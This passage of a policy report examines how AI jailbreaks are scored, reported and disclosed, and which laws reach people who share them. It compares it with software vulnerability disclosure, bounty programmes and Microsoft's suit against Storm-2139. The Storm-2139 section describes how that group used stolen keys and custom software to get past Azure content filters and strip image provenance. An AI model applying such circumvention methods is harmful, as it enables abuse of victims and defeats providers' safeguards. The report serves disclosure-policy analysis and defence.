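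As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline changes with what attackers can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little today, because criminals already sell that service, but it could score higher if the model made the attack better than anything on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful and that companies can handle it through their ordinary procedures. It advises people not to rely on the framework before comments close on December 21.

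CNAS had already proposed four axes of its own in June. Universality is how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, and depth is whether it lasts through a long session of agent work. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the model's resulting output is, ranging from already available material to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

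| What the assessor judges | Anthropic | The Forum's version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How little effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
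| Whether it lasts through long agent sessions | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Result | Five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A rating from low to critical | No numerical score |
| Field | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Any |

CNAS's version is the least precise of the three, but it is the only one that could be applied to a chemical or biological weapons jailbreak without being rewritten. Its diffusion axis also separates an openly published technique from an openly published prompt, whereas Anthropic's draft treats the two alike.

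### How posting changes a score

Under all three schemes, publication can make a jailbreak more severe. Suppose Ines's ransomware jailbreak scores 2 on the Forum's scale for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Finding it took expensive computing, so it scores 0 for ease of discovery, for a total of 6 points out of 12. Ines posts the prompt, anyone can now look it up, and the total rises to 9. Neither the model nor the prompt has changed. (The final rating may rise less steeply than the points, because capability gain limits it.)

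Posting matters much less if Ines shows only a screenshot, or if the jailbreak provides no capability gain. If a technique is obvious enough to be effectively public, Anthropic gives it the full discoverability score even before anyone posts it. The Amazon technique may well qualify, since any programmer could have typed a similar request by accident.

Confidentiality lowers the score only if the provider trusts the person who promises it. Amazon would presumably count as a trusted reporter. An anonymous hobbyist who made the same promise might not, so the same unpublished jailbreak could get different scores depending on who found it.

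### Could a provider's scale become a legal threshold?

If a statute banned publishing any jailbreak above, say, CJS-2, a court would have to decide whether to score the jailbreak as it stood before or after publication. Before publication, the score would be lower because Ines had not yet shared it, and a dangerous post might escape the law. After publication, her own post would add to the severity for which the law punished her. There is some logic to that, since making a dangerous jailbreak available is the harm the statute would target. Drafters could also leave out discoverability and use only the other three axes.

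Giving Ines fair warning would be harder. To know whether she may publish, she would have to compare the jailbroken model with every widely available alternative, on tasks she may lack the expertise to judge. The answer could change within weeks, when somebody releases a new model. In June, Anthropic and the government had Amazon's report, expert staff and access to the models, and still disagreed about how serious the finding was. A lone researcher could hardly do better, and might stay silent about a trivial flaw to be safe.

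Providers also have an interest in the score, and whether they want it high or low depends on the law. If a high score could lead to a recall, as in June, Larkspur would want jailbreaks of its models to score low. If a high score made publishing a jailbreak illegal, Larkspur might prefer a high one, to keep an embarrassing failure out of the news. Anthropic lets staff raise a score but never lower it, which is a reasonable precaution for deciding what to patch. In a law on publication, however, the same rule would let a company's employees make a lawful post unlawful.

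Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests many of their models before release, but dispute the severity of what it reports. Techzine warns that Anthropic could gain a lasting advantage by laying the groundwork for rules that its competitors must follow. More companies share in writing the Forum's version, including OpenAI, which was not one of Anthropic's original partners, but all of them sell models or have invested in companies that do.

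The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the established scale for ordinary software flaws, shows the risk of turning scores into legal duties. It rates flaws from 0 to 10, but its basic scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), US federal agencies had to set their repair deadlines largely by these scores until a directive replaced the scores with a decision procedure.

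Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreak scales unless they take into account which systems the jailbroken model can reach. It would rather see an independent standards group maintain the scale, and favours one at OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. (Its author is a founding member of that project.)

The law could use a provider's rating scale more modestly, only to clear people. A statute could protect anyone who publishes a jailbreak with no capability gain and leave other cases to other tests. A company's habit of rounding ratings up would then do less damage, although someone would still have to decide what counts as no gain.

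Having the government do the scoring would remove the companies' conflict of interest, and CNAS proposes a standing process for this run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. But in June the government withheld its evidence, and Anthropic complained that it had received only a verbal account. Someone accused of publishing a dangerous jailbreak would need to be able to examine the tests behind the score and have an independent expert repeat them. That could be difficult because the tests would contain the jailbreak.

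## What software security learned about publishing flaws, and how far it applies

Security researchers and software companies have argued for decades over when to publish a flaw in an ordinary program. They face a problem like the one Ines has with Larkspur, because the same information helps the company fix the flaw and helps attackers exploit it. Their debate has led to measurements of how companies and attackers react to publication, which the debate over jailbreaks has not.

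### Three positions

Some people favour secrecy, where the finder tells only the vendor (the company that makes the program), or nobody, and the public never gets the details. This protects users as long as attackers don't find the flaw themselves. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied real undisclosed flaws for the report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Their main result, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, was that different groups rarely find the same flaw. If they are right, a finder's silence often protects people, but it also gives the vendor little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

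Others think whoever finds a flaw should publish all the details immediately. Users can then switch off the affected feature or stop using the program, and the vendor is publicly embarrassed, but attackers get the details on the same day.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping flaws secret and publishing them immediately. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has organised it since 1988. A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC, which contacts the affected vendors privately. CERT/CC normally publishes the flaw about 45 days after first contacting them, whether or not a patch exists. It can publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the flaw is unusually hard to fix.

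The arrangement depends on a fixed publication date. A vendor can't keep a flaw secret forever by doing nothing, and the researcher knows when they can publish. If researchers had to wait for a patch, the slowest vendors could keep their flaws secret the longest.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

The best-known study of vendors' behaviour supports the argument that publicity puts pressure on them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to estimate how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment if it hadn't already done so. Disclosure multiplied that likelihood by nearly two and a half. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5% would cut users' average wait from 50 days to 20.

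Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. A well-known coordinator may put extra pressure on vendors, but CERT/CC may also have handled the more important cases.

The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) re-examined the records, which cover 2001 to 2003, and concluded that private reporting made patches about 35% slower on average, after allowing for severity and a few other factors. The difference was around 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, probably because researchers tended to report dangerous flaws privately and vendors repaired those first.

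These percentages are rough. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, and the post labels its main variable in a way that would reverse the result if taken literally. Still, it makes sense that publicity would matter less for severe flaws, because vendors already hurry to fix them. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the case for publishing them to force a repair is weakest for the most dangerous ones.

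A later industry study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found less support for the idea that publishing flaws pressures companies to fix them. It followed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2019. When someone released working attack code before a patch existed, attackers got a 47-day head start on defenders, according to an SC Magazine article on the research. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that early release did not make companies treat the repair as urgent.

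This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues. They measured how fast vendors wrote patches after a flaw became public, whereas the Kenna study was largely about working attack code and the security teams protecting their own networks. A vendor may respond to bad publicity by writing a patch even if its customers are slow to install it. The difference between describing a flaw and releasing attack code resembles that between describing a jailbreak and posting a ready-to-paste prompt.

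### Attacks before and after publication

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the public knows about it. Such attacks are hard to count because nobody is looking for them at the time. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec Research Labs looked for them in old records instead. According to eWeek, the records came from about 11 million systems belonging to customers who had agreed to share data from their antivirus software.

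*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains the method. The researchers began with malicious files that antivirus software had identified as exploiting a known flaw. They then searched the history of files reported from customers' computers to find when each had first appeared. If a file was circulating before the flaw became public, someone had used it in a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws exploited between 2008 and 2011, including 11 not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000 (The Register, 2012).

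The "up to" figure is a maximum, and the increase for a typical flaw may have been much smaller. It also counts attempted attacks, including those on computers that were already patched, so the damage probably rose less than the number of attacks did. The method could detect only files that had reached participating customers and that Symantec later recognised, so an attacker who chose a few targets carefully could easily escape detection.

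The 312 days count against secrecy, since attackers were exploiting these flaws for most of a year while the public knew nothing, but the surge afterwards counts against publishing before a patch is ready. The study is weak evidence of how often secrecy fails, however, because it included only flaws that someone had exploited.

### How both effects can hold at once

Publishing a flaw can make the vendor fix it sooner, but it can also attract many more attackers until the flaw is fixed. Whether users are better off depends on the size of each effect.

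Suppose a small gang is exploiting a flaw ten times a day. If everyone else stays silent and the vendor takes 300 days to notice and repair it, the gang makes 3,000 attacks. If a researcher publishes everything at once, attacks might jump to 1,000 a day, but the vendor finishes the patch in 20 days, for a total of 20,000 attacks. If attacks rose only to 100 a day, the total would be 2,000, and immediate publication would be better than secrecy.

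Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor might have 45 days to write the patch in private, during which the gang makes 450 attacks. After publication, other attackers join in, but they can harm only people who haven't installed the patch. Coordinated disclosure does best in this example because the deadline puts pressure on the vendor before other attackers learn of the flaw. The drawback is that the gang's victims could have protected themselves earlier if they had known about the flaw, which is why CERT/CC may publish early when attacks are under way.

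A single deadline won't suit every flaw, though. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) examined 131 flaws in five open-source programs. The developers took an average of 52 days after disclosure to release a patch. They patched 43% of the flaws within a week but took more than 30 days to patch a third of them.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A software patch usually closes a defined flaw. Programmers change a few dozen lines of code, and the attack no longer works. The first attempt doesn't always succeed. Huang and colleagues found detailed records for 21 of the flaws they studied, and nine of these took two to six attempts to fix. In one case the last attempt came 96 days after the first. But everyone can normally agree, in the end, that the flaw is gone.

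A jailbreak rarely has a clear point at which it is fixed. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most of the well-known prompts, but simple rewording made many of them work again. "Publish after the fix" is therefore a vague rule for jailbreaks. Ines may wait forever if she waits until no variant works, but if she publishes as soon as Larkspur blocks her own prompt, she gives attackers a good starting point for finding a variant that Larkspur missed.

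A set date solves the first problem, since Larkspur and Ines then don't have to agree on what counts as fixed. Publishing less can reduce the second. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with known kinds of jailbreak, which raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. They published their results and the broad families of technique that worked best, but withheld the prompts, templates and code from everyone except authorised auditors and trusted researchers. But other readers then have to take the findings partly on trust, and somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted researcher.

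Coordinated disclosure is more attractive for closed models than for ordinary software because the developer can update the model centrally. Larkspur's customers have nothing to install, so publishing a jailbreak after an effective patch exposes far fewer users than publishing a software flaw does. But early warnings are also less useful. The owner of a computer can switch off a faulty feature, whereas a potential victim of ransomware written with Larkspur's model has no control over its safeguards. Businesses that build products on the model could add their own filters, but most people benefit from early publication only if it leads Larkspur to patch the model sooner.

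Larkspur also has an emergency measure that many software vendors lack. Huang and colleagues found that users could avoid only about a quarter of the flaws they studied by changing a program's settings, and the change often disabled more than necessary. One flaw affected a single login method, but the recommended workaround switched off all of them. An AI provider can nearly always take a similarly crude step, such as blocking a whole topic, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5. This inconveniences legitimate customers, but a provider that could block a jailbreak temporarily has a weaker case for months of secrecy.

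The nearest software equivalent of an open-weight model is a device that never receives updates. Huang and colleagues mention Stagefright, a flaw discovered in 2015 that affected nearly a billion Android devices. Google's software had a patch by August of that year, but many phone models still had no usable patch when the group wrote its paper. With an open-weight model, delaying publication of a jailbreak may help the developer improve its next release and allow companies that host the model to adjust their filters, but it does not fix existing private copies.

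### A jailbreak that worked on many services

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Flaws in ordinary software can also affect many products, for instance when they share a component, and coordinators have long experience with such cases. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) applied that experience to jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

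Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many services with little change in wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published a note on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days to react and X had 17. The note describes both techniques in general terms but doesn't include a prompt.

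The procedure prevented companies from blocking publication by staying silent, but readers can't tell from the note which companies had patched their models or how well the patches worked. According to CERT/CC's summary, various vendors provided statements and changed their services. Of the seven companies with their own entries, however, only DeepSeek has a statement. DeepSeek argued that the finding was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The other six entries give the company's status as "unknown".

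CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own. The case therefore doesn't show how companies would behave if CERT/CC set a deadline for a much more dangerous flaw, when they would be more tempted to ask for extra time.

### Where researchers can report jailbreaks in late 2026

Most researchers who find a jailbreak would have to start with the provider. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the leading developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for biological jailbreaks through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent in July and doubled the main reward. In March, OpenAI (2026) also announced a separate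 public bounty for safety problems, but it mostly excludes jailbreaks.

| Provider | Route for a jailbreak report | Reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (biology) | Private bounty for universal jailbreaks; researchers must apply | Up to $35,000 | No disclosure of any jailbreak without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic (cyber) | Programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | None | No non-disclosure agreement; the finder may publish after coordinating the date |
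| OpenAI (biology) | Private bounty for universal jailbreaks; researchers must apply | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Prompts, answers, findings and communications are confidential |
| OpenAI (general safety) | Jailbreaks excluded, but some flaws with a direct path to harm may qualify | Case by case | The flaw must have a specific remedy |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | None | No guarantee of action on the legal form |
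| SpaceXAI | An email address | None | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None | None published for jailbreaks |

The information on Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are campaigning for better reporting channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms part of their account of Google. Google's bounty programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

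These programmes have large gaps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two private bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms of both mention only biology. Someone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak may have nowhere to submit it, even at the two companies with the best programmes. Anthropic's open programme accepts cyber jailbreaks, so Ines could have reported her ransomware prompt there if it had worked on Fable 5. OpenAI would have to make an exception to accept a similar jailbreak of one of its models.

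Anthropic's biology terms are also one-sided. Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part in it, while Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. Anthropic could therefore publish a paper on a serious weakness while the researcher who found it is not free to write about it.

Some organisations, such as Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, collect jailbreaks of any company's model. 0DIN claimed to have 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 at the time of the government's order, though it has a commercial interest in such counts. Because such programmes exist, someone who finds a jailbreak but dislikes the provider's terms can sometimes get paid elsewhere without going to a criminal.

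### The argument that people post because private reporting fails

Barton-Cooper's own experience is the clearest example of a failed report. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Under CERT/CC's rules, a researcher with an unresponsive vendor could at least count on publication after a set time. Barton-Cooper could either post the jailbreak, which would be obviously dangerous, or keep quiet while it continued to work.

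When more than 30 researchers proposed a new system for reporting AI flaws in 2025, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, described how reporting goes wrong. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, some people who find flaws share their methods on X, some tell only one company although many may be affected, and some tell nobody because they fear a ban or prosecution. The researchers wanted AI companies to give outsiders permission to test their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly.

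Non-disclosure agreements may drive people away too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite hostile reactions on the discussion site Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty, including one from a user who was interested in the work but thought the agreement was too much to ask. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, doesn't see why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement just to report a company's mistakes, especially without a guarantee of payment.

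This evidence supports the researchers' complaint better than their prediction that good reporting channels would reduce public posting. Some people post jailbreaks to get attention, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, and others want to keep using them, like the Discord users who kept their prompts off public platforms in 2023. Neither group has much reason to help a provider patch the flaw. A better reporting system would mainly change the behaviour of people who want the flaw fixed, who are also the most likely to write a careful report.

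Anthropic's two programmes offer a natural comparison. If public posts about its cyber jailbreaks become rarer while posts about biology don't, the open terms may be the reason, though other changes, such as stronger classifiers, could produce the same pattern. Nobody appears to have measured this yet.

### Why providers want confidentiality

Providers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A working prompt is dangerous until the patch takes effect, and variants may be dangerous afterwards. A jailbreak that one company has patched may also still work on a competitor's model. The test questions in a biology bounty would show an attacker which information the company considers most harmful, and details of the classifiers could help someone get around them.

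These reasons are strongest for biological weapons, because patching a model doesn't remove an answer it has already given. If a prompt helps someone find a software flaw, the people at risk may be able to repair the flaw before an attack. Anthropic could therefore reasonably be stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the government had forced Fable 5 off the market. Both explanations could be true.

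In the post that introduced its severity scale, Anthropic endorses the security community's view that responsible public disclosure of flaws in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. If that also holds for jailbreaks, at least after they are fixed, a permanent ban on mentioning them is hard to justify. Most of the danger comes from the prompt and the harmful answers, which a company can keep confidential while letting the finder say that its safeguards failed, how badly, and how long the fix took.

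Secrecy also protects a company's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk might help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company worried about this might prefer not to receive reports.

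Removing every confidentiality rule would be a mistake, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead want exceptions that allow disclosure to governments and other affected companies. Those exceptions would provide much of the benefit people expect from publication, without telling the general public about a jailbreak that still works.

### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house

Even researchers willing to report an AI flaw may find it difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Only three allow anonymous reports. One form has 53 fields and another has seven, and they sort flaws into different categories. Recipients want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the forms include this question.

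The researchers also found little evidence that AI companies pass reports to competitors, so a finder who wants to warn all of them must contact each one separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI, which they released in July 2026, is meant to replace those forms with one. The user first indicates whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports about such material don't go through the system, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. For everything else, the user fills in as few as six fields, chooses the recipients and gets a standard report that computers can process. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally, so there is no collection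 of unpatched jailbreaks for an attacker to steal.

At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose specialists can then contact the affected companies and issue public identifiers for a flaw, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but it can't force a company to reply or fix the flaw.

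Providers also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, it is hard to know whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others.

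Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually handing the process to an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade their severity by one public standard, notify every affected company and relevant government body at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each repair took, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on exposure windows.

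Such a body would need to keep working jailbreaks to test them, so it would be a more attractive target than FLARE-AI. It would also need companies' cooperation. If it depended on their money, it might hesitate to publish over their objections, and its deadlines would have little force if it hesitated.

CNAS would give this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it against other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. Government specialists could assess weapons-related answers that an independent group might not be allowed to handle. But the government would then control when the public finds out, whereas CERT/CC normally publishes at its deadline whatever the vendor wants. An intelligence agency may also have its own uses for a secret flaw, and governments have long debated whether to disclose the software flaws they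 hold. Researchers who distrust a company's non-disclosure agreement may not like this arrangement much better.

### Voluntary safe harbours

Researchers usually have to break a provider's rules to find a jailbreak. To test whether Larkspur's model will write ransomware, for example, they have to ask it to, which Larkspur's usage policy forbids. Software companies' disclosure programmes often include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly protect jailbreak research when the programme excludes jailbreaks.

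A provider could fix much of this by itself. It could say which tests it permits, require researchers to stop once they have enough evidence, and promise to restore any account that its automatic systems close by mistake. The promise would have to cover people outside the private bounties, since bounty participants already have permission.

But Larkspur can permit testing only on its own systems, and a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. If Ines wants to know whether her jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, she needs that company's permission too. Without it, she may have to report a flaw that could affect a dozen services after testing it on only one.

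## Laws that already reach jailbreak sharing

As of December 5, 2026, no country appears to have a law specifically against publishing AI jailbreaks, and no national legislature appears to be considering one. Nobody keeps a complete worldwide list, so an obscure bill may exist. As of August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills in the US Congress, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It covers publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, so it applies to the image rather than the prompt used to make it. Britain still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

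People who share jailbreaks can break older laws on hacking, copyright and helping others commit crimes. Legislators mostly had programs and stolen passwords in mind when they wrote these laws, so some of them are hard to apply to a jailbreak that is just a paragraph of ordinary English. Constitutional protection for speech may further limit how they apply.

### American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Ines doesn't access Larkspur's computers when she posts a prompt, so the Act is more likely to apply to her earlier tests, when she sent the prompt to those computers.

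In the leading case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in an official database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. He would have broken this part of the law only if he had entered files or other areas of the computer that were closed to him.

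Ines has an account, so the gate to Larkspur's model is open to her, and asking for ransomware looks like a forbidden use of a service she is allowed to access. Larkspur could reply that its classifier is another gate, which she got past by deception. But the classifier doesn't block access to a stored file, because the model writes the ransomware on request. Ines probably has the better argument, though the Supreme Court left open whether a company's written terms can also close a gate, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on jailbreaks.

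The Act also forbids trafficking in passwords or similar information that lets someone access a computer without authorization, if the trafficker intends to defraud. Like a password, a jailbreak unlocks something, but its user normally has an account already.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helps Ines, but the department can change it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also covers only tests for security flaws. By most definitions, a model that writes ransomware has a security flaw, but it's less clear that a model that writes racist jokes does.

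### Copyright law and circumvention tools

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act protects digital locks on copyrighted works. It forbids people to break these locks or to supply tools designed mainly for breaking them. The ban on tools matters more for jailbreak sharing because it covers distribution, and a copyright owner who sues under it needn't prove that the distributor wanted anyone to commit a crime. A criminal case is harder to bring because prosecutors must show that the supplier acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A seller therefore risks up to five years in prison for a first offence, while someone who posts a tool for nothing in return risks only a lawsuit.

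Larkspur would first have to identify a copyrighted work behind the lock. It doesn't clearly own the ransomware its model writes, and although it owns its software, Ines never gets a copy. American appeals courts disagree about how much it matters that she doesn't. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers tried to stop a rival from selling compatible remotes, arguing that they bypassed a lock on the opener's software. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because opening a garage door had no reasonable connection with copyright infringement.

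The Ninth Circuit declined to require such a connection in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and evaded Blizzard's cheat-detection software. Although the program's users were paying players, the court held that MDY had supplied an illegal circumvention tool, because the detection software controlled access to the live game world. An AI provider would much prefer this precedent, because its customers also pay for a service on the company's computers, and a jailbreak gets them past the company's checks.

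The safeguard must also effectively control access to the work. In December 2025 a federal court in New York decided that a robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay out, does not meet this requirement. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) quotes the judge's explanation that a crawler gets in simply by "impertinently disregarding the request". An instruction in a system prompt is arguably a similar request, but a classifier can withhold the answer.

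The same court let a similar claim by Sony go ahead in April 2026. The court could not classify YouTube's technical protections without more facts, according to internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*. Larkspur's claim might survive its early stages for the same reason, and Ines could spend a great deal on lawyers before winning.

It is also doubtful whether a prompt counts as a tool under Section 1201, which covers any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof". A program that automates jailbreaks fits easily, as does paid access, but a paragraph telling a model to play a character is harder to describe as any of these.

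Section 1201 of the Copyright Act has permanent exceptions for some security testing, and the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused to add an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came more from companies' control over their own platforms than from section 1201. If a court disagrees, these researchers have no dedicated exemption to rely on.

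The temporary exemptions cover only the act of getting past a lock, never supplying tools for it. Even a broad exemption would have protected Ines's tests but not a program she posted afterwards.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

Under federal law, a person who helps with a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it if the helper intended to assist that crime. If Ines posts her prompt for anyone to read, she usually knows of no particular attack and so can hardly intend to help with one. Intent is much easier to prove against a seller who discusses with a customer which hospital to extort.

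The Supreme Court also took a narrow view of responsibility for other people's wrongs in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case (March 25, 2026, according to internetcases). Microsoft (2026) reads the decision as holding that a company isn't liable for copyright infringement merely because it knew of the infringement and assisted. Microsoft has an interest in that reading because it was defending itself against a claim that it had helped OpenAI copy books. The decision doesn't govern criminal cases, but it would make a civil claim against someone who merely posted a prompt harder to win, at least in copyright.

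A separate federal law covers instructions for making explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Distributing such instructions is a crime if the person intends someone to use them for a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular recipient plans to. If Ines leaves a bomb recipe legible in her screenshot, the recipe is clearly the kind of information this law covers, but sharing it is a crime only if she has that intent or knowledge. A prompt that would make the model write the recipe is less directly connected to making a bomb, and a court might not treat it as information about how to make one.

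### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft invokes several of these laws in its case against the Storm-2139 network, whose customers allegedly made fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen credentials and purpose-built software to produce thousands of harmful images with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses.

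Microsoft discovered the operation in late July 2024, when it noticed prohibited images being made with its customers' API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to show that it may use a service. Someone had stolen keys from several companies, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint does not specify exactly how, but Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* refers to exposed credentials the group had collected from public sources.

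The group used two pieces of software. One, called de3u, let users describe the image they wanted on a simple page, without writing code. The other relayed their requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached. According to Microsoft, de3u was also designed to keep the service from rewriting users' prompts into safer ones, and it showed when the content filter had rejected a request, which helped the group work out how to get past the filter. The system could also remove the hidden data that identified an image's origin.

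Some members created the tools. Others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels, with detailed instructions. Their customers then made the images.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The case began under seal, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, and became public in January 2025. By then the judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft also got faster access to evidence and could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators.

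Members of the group responded by speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers, blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers and suppliers, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In March it referred the case to the Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol, according to Microsoft (2025).

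The complaint makes seven claims:

- Unauthorized access to computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- Circumvention of digital locks, under section 1201.
- Trafficking in circumvention tools, under the same section.
- False designation of origin, because hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source.
- Racketeering, based on fraud committed with the stolen keys.
- Trespass, under Virginia law, for the burden on Microsoft's computers.
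- Interference with Microsoft's contracts with the customers whose keys the group stole.

Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 violations under each of the two copyright claims. As an alternative to its actual losses, it would accept between $200 and $2,500 per violation, which for 2,500 violations is between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists cases up to June 2026, reports that the company seized the group's domains. It mentions no judgment or arrest, though it reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases. Law360's page tracking coverage of the suit, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists only a January 2025 article about the seizure.

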